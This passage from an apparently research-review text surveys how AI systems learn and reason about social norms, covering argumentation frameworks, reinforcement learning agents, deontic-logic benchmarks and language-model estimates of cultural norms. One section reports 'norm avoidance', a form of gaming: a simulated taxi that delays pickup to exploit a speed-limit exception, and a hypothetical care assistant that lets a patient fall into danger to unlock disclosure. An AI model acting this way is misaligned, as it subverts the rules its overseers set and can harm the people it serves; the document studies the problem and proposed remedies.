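These were trained people working from a written text, but a family has neither a text nor a court. The father may believe that only he can decide what counts as an emergency, while his daughter may believe that he is the least suitable person to decide.

### Learning norms from what people say

One response is to have the system collect norms from people instead of asking a designer to write them. Olson's doctoral thesis, *A Formal Theory of Norms* (2025), combines three components to do this. The first infers which norms a person believes in from their statements, and resolves conflicts between earlier and later statements. The second combines statements from many people to estimate what a population believes, allowing for ambiguous statements and unreliable speakers. It uses Dempster–Shafer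 theory, a relative of probability theory in which evidence can leave part of its weight uncommitted, so the system can distinguish disagreement from a lack of evidence. The third decides which of these norms the system should adopt.

That last step is a safeguard against manipulation by users. Olson discusses Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that the company withdrew in 2016 after users got it to post abuse. A system that adopts whatever its population believes would be open to the same attack, so Olson's system also reasons from moral principles that do not depend on what people tell it. This partly combines Hadfield's kind of normative competence with Lazar's.

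Olson built a version of the theory and tested it in three ways. One test used 105 sentences such as "You should not eat in the library", which the program had to break down into a behaviour, a context and a judgement. Another used SocialBot, a program that learns people's privacy preferences in conversation and changes its behaviour when they change their minds. In one exchange it refuses to tell Jan what Karli likes because Karli believes this is not permissible. The third consisted of 34 questions about moral norms and 75 about conventional ones.

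SocialBot's refusal is close to what the father wants from his assistant, and the theory deals directly with variation between people and change over time. The theory is weaker on norms that nobody has stated, because the program learns from statements. Olson opens by complaining that Google Assistant does not know it shouldn't announce the weather while he is asleep. His program could learn this if someone said it, but people rarely say such things until they have been woken up. Olson also defines a norm as a judgement of a behaviour that may depend on context, which leaves out the expectations that Bicchieri considers essential. People who endorse a norm in conversation may not expect anyone to follow it.

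### Translating written rules with language models

Some norms are already in writing, in laws, codes of practice and the rules of institutions, and the obstacle there is labour. According to Horner and colleagues, an experienced coder can translate only four or five pages a day, and burnout is a serious concern. They therefore tested whether language models could translate part of an Australian code on how telephone companies must handle complaints. A typical result looks like this:

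complaint(X), consentConsumer(X) ⇒ [P] closeComplaint(X)

In words, if X is a complaint and the customer consents, the company may close it. The test covered 22 passages, for which experts had written 52 rules. A version of GPT-4o with extra training on other passages produced 45 rules, of which 36 matched an expert's rule in both conditions and conclusion. Its precision (the share of its rules that were right) was 80%, and its recall (the share of the experts' rules it found) was 69%, which no model exceeded. GPT-4o without the extra training had the highest precision, 80.6%, when it saw all the passages at once, but it matched only 29 rules.

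The comparison is harsh in one respect, because a model loses marks for splitting an expert's rule into two correct ones or including something the expert left out. In the final tests, the models never confused an obligation with a permission, but their typical mistakes were harder to spot. In one early example, a model wrote four rules about when a company may close a complaint but omitted the general rule that the company must otherwise keep it open. Models also used terms inconsistently. Where the experts always used "resolvable15Days", models wrote "resolveIn15Days" in one passage and "resolvedBy15Days" in another. A person can see that these mean the same thing, but the program treats them as unrelated, so a rule that depends on one will never be triggered by the other. Giving the models a list of terms they had already used made them reuse terms in the wrong places.

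The study left out priorities between rules because the passages contained few of them. This is a large omission for anyone who hopes to do the same with social norms, where much depends on which norm takes priority when norms conflict.

*PolicyKG* (2026), which translates institutional policies, found that even sorting rules by type can be difficult. The small model Mistral 7B correctly labelled 86.9% of the rules as obligations, permissions or prohibitions, but it identified only 65.3% of the 75 permissions and labelled 22 of them as obligations. The paper attributes this to the word "may", which can express permission ("visitors may stay until eight") or possibility ("visitors may find the ward noisy").

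### Can language models do without the formulas?

A language model doesn't need a definition of "emergency" to respond sensibly to someone who has been dizzy for three days. It was trained on many accounts of families, illnesses and broken confidences, and it can recognise exceptions that no designer listed. This ability makes formalisation unnecessary only if models also draw consistent conclusions from norms and apply explicit rules correctly.

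*Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models reason consistently about norms. Its benchmark has two tasks. In one, the model must determine whether a conclusion follows from a single premise, such as "You are not permitted to litter". In the other, it must do the same for syllogisms, which have two premises. Each task also has a version about knowledge, which uses "certain" and "possible" in place of "obligatory" and "permitted", because the two kinds of reasoning share much of their logical structure. The benchmark contains 1,120 normative problems and 960 about knowledge.

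The table shows how often (in per cent) five models accepted each of four valid inferences when the prompt contained no worked examples. The two inferences in each domain are contrapositives, which are logically equivalent, so a consistent reasoner would accept both or neither.

| Model | Obligatory, so permitted | Not permitted, so not obligatory | Certain, so possible | Impossible, so not certain |
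|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57 | 100 | 92 | 75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 38 | 82 | 62 | 55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82 | 100 | 97 | 60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 87 | 40 | 88 |
| Phi-4 | 68 | 93 | 93 | 67 |

Under axiom D of deontic logic, anything obligatory is also permitted. This is about the simplest inference in deontic logic, but GPT-4o rejected it in 43% of cases. The wording is part of the reason, because one of the benchmark's five phrases for permission is "can choose to". When told that people must look after their health, GPT-4o did not accept that they can choose to do so. Many English speakers would agree, since "can choose to" suggests that one may also choose not to. But if the five phrases were equally common, this one would account for at most 20 of the 43 percentage points.

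The other phrases may also mislead, though less severely, because people seldom call something permitted when they know it is required. In the same way, "not certain" suggests "possible", which would explain why most models had trouble inferring "not certain" from "impossible". But "not obligatory" also suggests "permitted", and inferring "not obligatory" from "not permitted" caused little trouble. So the models don't consistently follow either logic or ordinary usage.

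People usually reason more easily about norms than about other things. GPT-4o showed the same pattern on syllogisms, scoring 78% on norms and 63% on knowledge. On single-premise problems it did worse on norms, scoring 84% compared with 94% on knowledge. Much of that gap comes from disputed inferences that appear only in the normative version. On the eight patterns that both versions share, it scored 91% on norms and 94% on knowledge. Its score on all the single-premise norm problems rose to 97% when the prompt included one worked example of each pattern. Ozeki and colleagues caution that such gains may come from matching surface patterns.

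One of the disputed inferences is Ross's paradox, which Alf Ross described in 1941. In standard deontic logic, "You must post the letter" entails "You must post the letter or burn it", because posting the letter makes "You post the letter or burn it" true. Most people reject this inference, and the benchmark counts it as invalid. Four of the five models nevertheless accepted the same kind of inference, from "She must pay her taxes" to "She must pay her taxes or evade them".

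The content of a norm also affected accuracy. GPT-4o got 94% of single-premise problems right when the sentences agreed with common sense, but only 72% when they didn't, as in "It is not obligatory to care for your children". An assistant with this weakness would reason worst about the norms of groups whose customs contradict what it learned as common sense.

All five models are from 2024. Newer studies have mostly tested the other requirement, applying explicit rules. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks on US taxes, airline baggage fees, housing law and immigration appeals. The models either answered directly or translated the rules and facts into Prolog, a logic programming language, and let a program compute the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the hardest 35 tax calculations and 80 baggage cases.

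| Model | Tax, direct | Tax, Prolog | Tax, Prolog with examples | Baggage, direct | Baggage, Prolog | Baggage, Prolog with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 33.5 | 44.4 | 15.2 | 37.8 | 18.5 | 90.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.9 | 44.0 | 33.1 | 28.4 | 40.2 | 52.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.7 | 27.6 | 17.1 | 29.9 | 2.5 | 77.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.2 | 21.9 | 21.6 | 6.2 | 5.7 | 85.8 |

The gain from formal rules on the baggage task came with the worked examples. Without them, three of the four models did worse in Prolog than when they answered directly. The direct condition had no examples, so it is unclear how much they would have helped there. No method did well on taxes, and with only 35 cases the margins of error are around 15 points either way. Across the tests, Prolog's failures were more often programs that would not run, whereas direct answers were more often wrong. This is an advantage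 for Prolog because a family would notice an error message but might act on a wrong answer.

A few months later, *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) gave models the law as a searchable file, with tools for reading it and doing calculations. On the hard tax problems, GPT-5.2 rose from 30% to 60% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 36% to 54%. Weaker models got worse. Qwen3.5-35B fell from 34% to 11%, and on baggage fees every open model dropped to nearly zero while using far more text. The researchers had switched off extended reasoning in GPT-5.2, and all these models are older than the best current ones, so present systems may well do better. But these written rules have definite answers, so they are much easier to apply than the norm about emergencies.

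Researchers can also combine language models with formal logic. In *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026) had a language model translate moral explanations into logic and used a theorem prover to check whether the conclusion followed. When a proof failed, the model could revise the explanation up to three times. They compared four logics on 103 cases, many from medical ethics. GPT-4o did best with standard deontic logic, producing a valid explanation in 77.7% of cases, even though this is the logic that fails on Chisholm's example. The two logics built to handle contrary-to-duty obligations led to more malformed formulas. So a logic that handles norms better in theory can still give worse results if the model can't write it reliably.

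In one of their cases, a patient with a high fever refuses a simple treatment that would save his life. Respect for his autonomy is a reason to leave him alone, and his wellbeing is a reason to treat him. According to the explanation, he is too confused to make an autonomous choice, which undercuts the reason for leaving him alone, so he ought to get the treatment. The prover can confirm that this conclusion follows, but it has to assume that the patient is confused. The father and his daughter might disagree on that same point, whether he was confused when he asked for secrecy.

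## How can a system decide when norms conflict?

On the daughter's call, the assistant can't fully keep both the norm of confidence and the norm of care. A program that applies rules needs someone to rank the two. In *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017) propose deriving the ranking from the norms' purposes. For example, confidence protects privacy and care protects health. They argue that an agent that can reason about such values can justify keeping a norm in ordinary cases and breaking it in exceptional ones.

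They contrast this with two common ways of making agents obey. One is to remove forbidden actions from the agent's options. In their example, adapted from Hart's ban on vehicles in the park, the council puts bollards across the entrance. A designer can prove that no vehicle will get in, but if someone has a heart attack in the park, the bollards also keep out the ambulance, although the ban exists to keep park users safe. The other way is to attach a fixed penalty to each violation. The ambulance could then drive in, but the penalty would give its driver a reason not to. Either method can work if the designer has foreseen every situation, which is rarely possible outside a closed system.

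### Ranking values

Bench-Capon introduced value-based argumentation in 2003. It labels each argument in a Dung graph with the value it promotes. Researchers call a ranking of the values an audience, because the philosopher Chaïm Perelman held that the force of an argument depends on whom it addresses. If x attacks y, the attack fails for an audience that ranks y's value above x's, and otherwise succeeds. The system deletes the failed attacks and evaluates the remaining graph under the preferred semantics.

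Take two arguments about the daughter's call:

- T: tell her, because she can get him help (health).
- N: do not tell her, because he asked for confidence (privacy).

T and N attack each other. For an audience that ranks health above privacy, N's attack on T fails and T's attack on N succeeds, so the program accepts T and the assistant tells her. For an audience that ranks privacy above health, only N's attack succeeds, and the assistant keeps the secret. Without a ranking, the two arguments would be tied. Bench-Capon proved that with a ranking there is exactly one preferred extension, and it is non-empty, provided that no cycle of attacks consists entirely of arguments for the same value.

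Sometimes the ranking makes no difference. Suppose someone adds a third argument, W, that telling her is bad for his health because he will hide his next symptom if the assistant betrays him. W attacks T, and because both promote health, the attack succeeds for every audience. This defeats T, so N is accepted even by people who put health first. People with different priorities can agree on what to do, and a program can find such agreements by trying every ranking.

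The basic method doesn't account for how much is at stake. If health ranks above privacy, it justifies telling the daughter about a skipped vitamin pill just as much as about a skipped heart medicine. Bench-Capon and Modgil mention proposals for measuring how far an action promotes a value and for comparing sets of values, but they say researchers have not agreed on the best approach. When an action affects several values, their own method uses only the one the audience ranks highest.

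### Choosing how to break a norm

So far, a person has supplied the arguments. Bench-Capon and Modgil describe how a program can generate them from a diagram of the situation. Each point in the diagram is a possible state of the world, and each arrow leads from one state to another. An arrow stands for a combination of actions, one by each person involved, because the outcome usually depends on more than one person's actions. Labels on the arrows show which values the change promotes or demotes.

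The program generates arguments from the diagram using templates such as "do this, because it would prevent that and so promote safety". Some templates let the program look one move ahead, which allows a simple kind of planning. For example, the assistant could offer to call back this evening because that would give the father time to speak to his daughter first. Before weighing the arguments, the program also has to make assumptions about the current state and what the other people are likely to do.

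The main example is the British rule of driving on the left, which serves safety and progress. A driver finds a stationary obstacle in his lane while another car approaches in the other lane. Each driver can continue, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement, which makes 25 combinations. If the first driver stays in his lane, he either hits the obstacle or has to stop. If he changes lane, he collides head-on with the other car unless it gives way. If he mounts the pavement, he may hit pedestrians. Most people would stop and wait. If there is no oncoming car, he should break the rule by changing lane rather than mounting the pavement, because changing lane endangers nobody and lets him make progress.

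The assistant faces a similar choice if it decides that it must break the father's confidence. It could tell his daughter or ring his doctor, who already knows about his heart and could help him at least as well. Most people would prefer telling the doctor because it reveals less. But both actions promote health, so a method that compares only the highest-ranked value would treat them as equal. To choose the doctor, the assistant would then have to compare the two actions on privacy.

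Many drivers would say that passing an obstacle isn't a violation, since everyone accepts it as an exception. Bench-Capon and Modgil explain this with an idea from the philosopher R. M. Hare. Someone facing an unusual case works out from first principles that breaking a norm is justified, then remembers the main features of the case to avoid having to work it out again. On this view, an exception begins as a justified violation. An assistant could build up exceptions in the same way, although one mistaken judgement would then affect every later case like it.

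### Where the ranking comes from

An agent with a bad ranking of values could use this method to justify bad conduct. Bench-Capon and Modgil therefore want designers to look for the ranking that prevails in the society where the agent will act. One source is court decisions, since judges often have to choose between values when precedents conflict. A program called AGATHA searches for the ranking that best explains a set of cases. Bench-Capon and Modgil prefer such methods to machine learning from large datasets because they think machine learning is better at finding rules than exceptions. A single decision by a high court can establish an exception, even for a rare situation.

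The other source is stories that teach a moral, but a designer who takes rankings from stories still has to decide which ones to follow. One diagram covers both Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper and the parable of the Prodigal Son, since in each story one character works while the other plays, and the one who played later asks for food. The ant refuses and the grasshopper dies, whereas the father forgives his son and feeds him. In their analysis, the ant's refusal is justified by ranking justice above the grasshopper's life, and the father's forgiveness by ranking mercy above justice. Since the son repents, they also suggest a compromise norm of granting the first request for food but no later ones.

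A ranking that prevails in a society may also be unjust. Bench-Capon and Modgil extend the fable to a feudal society, where the powerful live off the food that others grow. If culture ranks above the pleasures of ordinary people, this arrangement is justified, because only the powerful have time for culture. Adding deference as a value gives the workers arguments for accepting their place. Bench-Capon and Modgil use this example to explain how such norms arise and last. They also say that some rankings are morally unacceptable, such as one that would let an ant with food to spare refuse to pay for singing he had asked for. But their method doesn't distinguish these rankings from acceptable ones.

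Rankings taken from human cases may not suit machines either. Alcaraz's doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), cites a study which found that people expect humans and artificial agents to meet different moral standards. A court might excuse a neighbour who let a secret slip because they were worried, while the father might never forgive a device that did so.

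Bench-Capon and Modgil worked through their examples by hand. They give a full diagram for the fable and a fragment of one for the traffic case, covering little more than a single moment on a road with two cars. They leave detailed models of more complex societies to later work.

### A position that several parties can share

A program that uses one ranking applies one audience's priorities to everybody. Jiminy, an advisor program designed by Beishui Liao and colleagues, instead starts from the norms of several stakeholders. As Alcaraz describes it, each stakeholder has an avatar, a set of rules that represents that stakeholder's norms and knowledge. The avatars are necessary because an agent often has to act before it can consult the stakeholders. In the designers' smart-home example, the stakeholders are the family, the manufacturer and the legal system.

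The program builds arguments from each avatar's rules and tries to resolve any conflict in three steps:

1. It checks whether the arguments, taken together, already settle the matter under one of Dung's semantics.
2. If not, it combines the stakeholders' rules, since their joint knowledge may resolve the conflict.
3. If that fails too, it applies rules about which stakeholder has priority in this kind of situation.

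Suppose the daughter's avatar contains the rule that the assistant should tell her about anything she can help with, and the father's avatar contains the rule that the assistant should keep his secrets unless his life is in danger. At the first step, the arguments based on these rules attack each other and neither wins. The doctor's avatar has no rule about secrets, but it contains the information that stopping this medicine suddenly can be fatal. At the second step, the program can combine this information with the father's exception to form an argument that no single avatar could have produced, and conclude that his request does not apply. The assistant then tells the daughter on the basis of a norm her father accepts, without anyone having to rank him below her.

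This result depends on who has an avatar. If the doctor had none, the program would move to the third step, where someone's ranking of the stakeholders would decide the outcome. The smart-home example treats "the family" as a single stakeholder, which would hide the disagreement between the father and his daughter. Somebody also has to write each avatar, and the father's would need to include an exception he may never have put into words.

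Alcaraz raises further problems with Jiminy. Every avatar is stored in the device, where others might read it, so a manufacturer with trade secrets or a father with private worries has reason to leave things out. The reasoning takes a lot of computation when a decision is needed. Jiminy also approves actions in advance and cannot learn from their consequences, so it may choose an action that looks permissible now but later makes a worse violation unavoidable.

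### Judges that shape what an agent learns

Reinforcement learning addresses this last problem. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and gradually learns which choices lead to the highest total reward. AJAR (A Judging Agents-based RL-framework), which Alcaraz developed with colleagues in an earlier project, adds a set of judging programs to this process. Each judge is responsible for one moral value and has its own graph of arguments. Some arguments count in favour of the agent's latest action, some count against it, and others only attack other arguments.

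After each action, the judge keeps the arguments that fit the situation and computes their grounded extension. One way to score the action is to divide the number of accepted arguments for it by the total number accepted for or against it. If no such arguments are accepted, the score is 0.5.

Suppose a privacy judge assesses how the assistant handled the daughter's call. "It did not mention the tablets" counts in favour, and "it sounded so evasive that she could guess" counts against. With one argument on each side, the score is 0.5. If the daughter already knew about the tablets, that fact attacks the objection, which no longer counts, and the score rises to 1. AJAR then combines the scores from all the judges with the reward for the agent's ordinary task.

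This last step is weak because, if the assistant's task is to satisfy callers, a high enough reward for a satisfied daughter can make up for a low privacy score. Alcaraz accepts such trade-offs between moral values but not for norms, which people treat as obligations. A fixed penalty has the same flaw, because if the agent's possible rewards have no upper limit, it may find one large enough to outweigh the penalty.

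π-NoCCHIO, the system that Alcaraz presents in the thesis, keeps the two things apart. (The π stands for the agent's policy, its learned way of choosing actions.) It combines stakeholder avatars like those in Jiminy, judgement after the fact as in AJAR, and a learning agent that Neufeld designed to follow norms. The avatars' arguments are no longer about what the agent should do. For each norm, they are about whether the situation creates an exception. If the norm stands and the agent has not complied with it, the agent receives a violation signal of −1.

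For example, one norm forbids a driverless taxi to stop on the road. The taxi company's avatar supplies the argument that taxis may stop to let customers in. The law enforcement avatar supplies the argument that this exception does not apply if there is a parking space nearby. In that case, law enforcement's argument defeats the company's, and the taxi must not stop on the road.

The agent learns to estimate the future reward and future violations for every action. It keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations, then picks from those the one with the highest expected reward. In Alcaraz's example, a customer is waiting by the road, the speed limit is 50 km/h, and there is a parking space nearby.

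| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive on at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive on at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive on at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The agent drives on at 50 km/h and picks up the customer at the parking space. It would make the same choice however large the reward for stopping on the road. A second version has a tolerance margin, which lets it accept a small increase in expected violations for a higher reward.

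### What the taxi learned

Alcaraz tested both versions in a simulated town of 10 by 10 squares, with three norms and two stakeholders. The norms forbid driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. The taxi earns 100 points for collecting a passenger and taking him to a building, and loses up to one point for every move. Training took two million steps, or about ten minutes on an ordinary computer.

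| Test | What was different | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi-A | nothing (the basic task) | the agent scored 77, when 79 was the most possible without a violation |
| Taxi-B | time costs nothing until a passenger is on board, and picking one up earns a bonus | the agent reached the maximum of 140.5 without a violation |
| Taxi-C | the speed limit sometimes applies even where there would be an exception | the agent obeyed it |
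| Taxi-D | a short cut crosses the pavement | only the tolerant version took it, at the cost of one violation |

These results show that an agent can learn to respect norms whose exceptions depend on arguments from two parties. They don't show how much the arguments contribute, because Alcaraz compared the two versions only with each other. An agent with a plain list of rules and exceptions might have done equally well in such a small town. The tests also left out some of the people the norms protect. Only the taxi company and law enforcement had avatars, so none represented pedestrians when the tolerant taxi drove over the pavement. The thesis mentions that designers could add avatars for the customer or the local council.

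The designer of π-NoCCHIO supplies rankings in three places. First, norms take priority over the task, except within the tolerance margin. Second, if two stakeholders' arguments attack each other and nothing else resolves the conflict, the system follows a fixed order of stakeholders. Third, the basic version counts all norms equally, so the agent tries to commit as few violations as possible. A home-care assistant built this way would treat betraying a confidence as no worse than ringing after nine in the evening. Alcaraz notes that designers can add weights or priorities to the norms.

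The finished agent no longer needs the avatars, so the designer can remove them and keep the stakeholders' information private. Investigators can reconnect them after an accident to see which norms applied. Removing the avatars solves one of Jiminy's problems but makes everyday decisions harder to contest. If the father objects to what the assistant did, the device contains only learned estimates, with no arguments for him to attack. An operator can switch certain norms on or off if the agent was trained with those switches, but nobody can add or reword a norm without retraining the agent.

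### Exceptions that an agent creates for itself

The agent achieved its perfect score in Taxi-B through an unwelcome strategy. In the simulation, a taxi carrying a passenger in the evening counts as late, and late taxis are exempt from the speed limit. Waiting carried no penalty in this test, so the agent learned to delay collecting the passenger until evening, when it could drive fast without committing a violation.

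Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. Roughly, an agent avoids a norm if it brings about the exception itself and then takes advantage of it, unless it had a legitimate separate goal that it couldn't reach in any other way. It also avoids a norm if the exception arose by chance but the agent could have reached its goal while complying. In the home-care case, if the assistant is rewarded for keeping the daughter informed but may break her father's confidence only when he is in danger, it might earn the most reward by no longer reminding him to take his tablets, so that he ends up in danger and it can tell her.

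This is a problem for any system that reasons with exceptions, and better arguments alone don't solve it. The arguments that the taxi is late and that the father is in danger are both true, but the right decision depends on how the situation came about. A graph of the present situation doesn't include that history unless someone adds it.

Alcaraz's remedy is for the agent to also learn how likely each action is to bring about an exception, and to track whether it was responsible for one. Alcaraz tests three versions of this on six problems, each with only a few states and no element of chance. In one, a tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is behind schedule, so it can earn more by waiting at a stop for extra passengers and then speeding. By Alcaraz's own definition of correct behaviour, an agent that only maximised its reward behaved correctly in one of the six problems, and the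 three new versions did so in four, five and all six. The most successful version requires the designer to label which outcomes count as legitimate goals.

One of the six problems shows how debatable such labels can be. A household's energy system uses less than its share to leave some for its neighbours, and its low consumption then entitles it to buy extra energy cheaply. Alcaraz thinks the system should be free to do both, but accepts that others may disagree. A rule that blocked the purchase would also penalise households that were only being generous.

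### Principles nobody could reasonably reject

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism offers a different way to settle conflicts between people. It permits an action if the agent can justify it to everyone it affects, using principles that none of them could reasonably reject. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* turns this test into a program. It adopts three of Scanlon's conditions for an objection. A person must make the objection on her own behalf, it must concern the effect on an individual rather than total welfare, and anybody in her position must be able to make it.

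The program uses values such as privacy and autonomy because of the third condition. For each person, the program has a number for how strongly they think the action affects each value. If the number reaches a threshold, the program turns it into a moral reason. ASPIC+ rules then connect the reason to a conclusion for or against the action if certain facts hold. When two arguments conflict, the one with the higher number wins.

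In the paper's worked case, a household assistant knows that someone has secretly smoked a cigarette, and it is now talking to another person, perhaps the smoker's partner. Should it tell? The threshold is 2, and the numbers are these:

| Value | Smoker | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 3 | 1 |
| Autonomy | 2 | 2 |

The partner's concern for privacy falls below the threshold, so the program drops it. The remaining rules work as follows:

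1. A person whom the information is about, and who is not the one receiving it, has a privacy concern.
2. If that person also considers the information sensitive, the assistant should not tell.
3. If that person has consented, rule 2 does not apply.
4. If the person receiving the information could make better choices with it, the assistant should tell.

The smoker has not consented, so rules 1 and 2 give an argument for silence with a strength of 3. Rule 4 gives the partner an argument for telling with a strength of 2. The smoker's autonomy also reaches the threshold but produces no argument, because the smoker is not receiving information. The argument for silence is stronger, so the assistant keeps the secret.

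The program compares objections one by one and never adds them up. If four relatives each had a reason of strength 2 for wanting to know, the smoker's reason of strength 3 would still outweigh theirs. This protects one person with a serious objection from many people with minor ones, which is a large part of contractualism's appeal. The paper's example is a driverless car that can avoid a pedestrian only by scratching its paintwork. The pedestrian's objection to being hit clearly outweighs the owner's objection to a scratch, and would even if the car had ten owners. But if the car had to hit either one pedestrian or two, and all three had equally strong objections, the program would reach no verdict.

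This framework handles the father's case differently from value-based argumentation, where an audience that ranks health first accepts the argument that the daughter should know because his health is at risk. The daughter cannot make that argument in this framework, because the paper rules out objections based solely on physical harm to someone else. She can object on her own behalf, for instance because the news would affect her plans. Any objection about his health would have to come from him, and its strength would depend on how much he thinks his health is at stake. If he believes the tablets are useless, he may give his health a 1 and his privacy a 3, and his daughter would not be told.

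That respects his autonomy, but it fits badly with Scanlon's third condition. Anyone who has stopped taking a heart medicine has a strong reason to stay alive, whether or not he sees the danger. If the numbers reflect only what this man thinks, they no longer represent what anyone in his position could object to. The paper acknowledges that the link between the strength of an argument and reasonable rejection is still informal.

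The program also differs from Scanlon's theory in that it evaluates a single act of telling, while his test applies to principles for everyone to live by. A principle that assistants may reveal secrets whenever a listener would benefit affects everyone who might confide in an assistant, including people who would stop confiding because of it. The program's calculation about one cigarette leaves out their objections.

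The numbers also have to be on the same scale for different people, and nothing ensures that the smoker's 3 and the partner's 2 are. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* grants that people could manipulate the result by misstating their preferences. A partner who understood the system could change the result by answering 4. The paper expects that, in practice, designers will set the numbers or a system will infer them from context. That makes exaggeration harder, but the people affected no longer state how strong their own objections are.

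The cigarette example is the framework's only full demonstration, and it involves two people, two values and one decision. The program can use only values that someone has entered, so considering the smoker's health would require new rules. It decides once, without letting anyone reply, and it ignores the effects of earlier decisions. The paper proposes extending it to a dialogue in which people can challenge one another's reasons and revise their positions. In such a dialogue, the father might lower his number for privacy if he heard that his daughter had already noticed the full pill box and was more frightened by the silence than she would be by the truth.

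## How well do language models read social situations?

The programs in the last two sections use only the norms and values that someone has entered. A language model has far more to draw on, because its training text contains many descriptions of what people did and how others reacted. Researchers disagree about how much social knowledge models gain from this text and how well they use it.

### Collecting norms as sentences

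The first large attempts to teach norms to language models collected the norms as sentences. For Social Chemistry 101, a dataset from 2020, Maxwell Forbes and colleagues gathered situations, many of them from online forums, and paid people to write nearly 300,000 short rules for them. *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks her boyfriend to stop being friends with his ex. One rule for this case is that it's okay to ask a partner to stop doing something that makes you uncomfortable.

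Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in 2021, learned from about 1.7 million judgements of this kind. Users typed in an action and got a verdict. Delphi handled some exceptions well, judging that killing a bear was wrong but that killing one to save one's child was acceptable. Critics soon found that small changes in wording could flip its verdicts, and that it approved of genocide "if it makes everybody happy". Delphi gave no reasons, so users couldn't check what a verdict depended on, but a pleasant phrase seemed to count for more than the act itself. Critics also objected to treating the pooled opinions of paid annotators as a standard of right and wrong.

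### Predicting how appropriate people find things

Newer models know a lot about everyday norms, at least American ones. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) paired 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. In a 2023 survey, 555 Americans had each rated 50 of these from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked four models to estimate the average rating for every scenario, then compared how far each model's estimates and each person's own ratings were from the actual averages.

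| Model | Average error in points | People it beat | People it beat, estimates rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The last column is the fairer one, because people could answer only in whole numbers.

Even so, the comparison favours the models, which had to predict the average while people gave their own views. Someone who sees nothing wrong with bringing a dog to church would count as inaccurate, even if they knew that most people disapprove. Strimling and colleagues reply that such ratings mostly report what people take the shared norm to be. A follow-up by the same group, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), handles this better by comparing six models with 320 people who also estimated the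 norms. The models still did better than most of the people.

The models' mistakes show gaps in their knowledge. People rated reading in church 6.4 on average, while GPT-4.5 estimated 2.7. Strimling and colleagues suspect that people were thinking of hymns and scripture, and that the model treated reading as a private distraction from the service. All four models also rated mumbling at the movies at least two points too low. Mumbling generally sounds bad, but it is the considerate way to talk in a cinema.

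The errors of any two models had a correlation between 0.29 and 0.60, so the models tended to be wrong in the same direction. Asking a second model is therefore a weak check on the first. The survey method dates from a 1974 study, so the training text may have included published ratings, but mistakes as large as the one about church suggest that GPT-4.5 was not just reproducing them.

### The same behaviour in ninety societies

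Models do much worse at estimating how norms differ between countries. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average rating in each society.

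The models underestimated the differences between societies. The spread of their estimates was only 43% to 49% of the spread in the survey. If people in one country rated a behaviour at −1 and people in another rated it at 1, a model would typically put the two ratings about one point apart instead of two.

The models were also poor at identifying which societies were more accepting of a behaviour. For each scenario, the researchers correlated a model's estimates with the survey averages across societies. The mean correlation ranged from 0.23 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A correlation of 0.33 accounts for about a tenth of the variation between societies. The models did best on kissing and flirting, and worst on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences when someone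 finds the behaviour vulgar.

These results are compatible with the good American scores. Most people everywhere disapprove of shouting at a funeral, and a model that has learned this can rank scenarios well within any one country while still predicting poorly where people disapprove of shouting most.

Asking in the local language raised the correlations slightly, by 0.04 to 0.12, in a test on 16 societies, but the estimated differences between them remained too small. Algeria and Saudi Arabia had used the same Arabic questionnaire, and none of the models reproduced the difference between them in either English or Arabic.

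When the researchers named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to the ones they gave for the United States. For the fourth model, the United States was second closest. But these answers weren't especially close to what Americans had said in the survey, so the models seem to default to their own portrayal of Americans.

The survey's samples are an imperfect standard, but they probably don't explain most of the failure. The participants were volunteers, on average 70% of them students, so a model might be right about a country and wrong about this sample. But when Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5 about university students specifically, the average correlation with the students' answers rose only from 0.28 to 0.30. They also point out that the survey's results on values such as belief in God agree well with nationally representative surveys.

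Even with a perfect score, the home-care assistant would still need to learn what the family it works for expects, which may differ from the national average. The son-in-law's country is some evidence of what he expects to be told, but his own answer would be much better evidence.

### Scenes and objects

Survey questions describe the behaviour and the situation, but a robot in a kitchen has to recognise both for itself. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,853 questions about short first-person videos. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, so the norm of helping conflicts with the norm of staying safe. The model picks the most appropriate next action from five options, then the best justification for it. In a separate task, it marks every sensible option.

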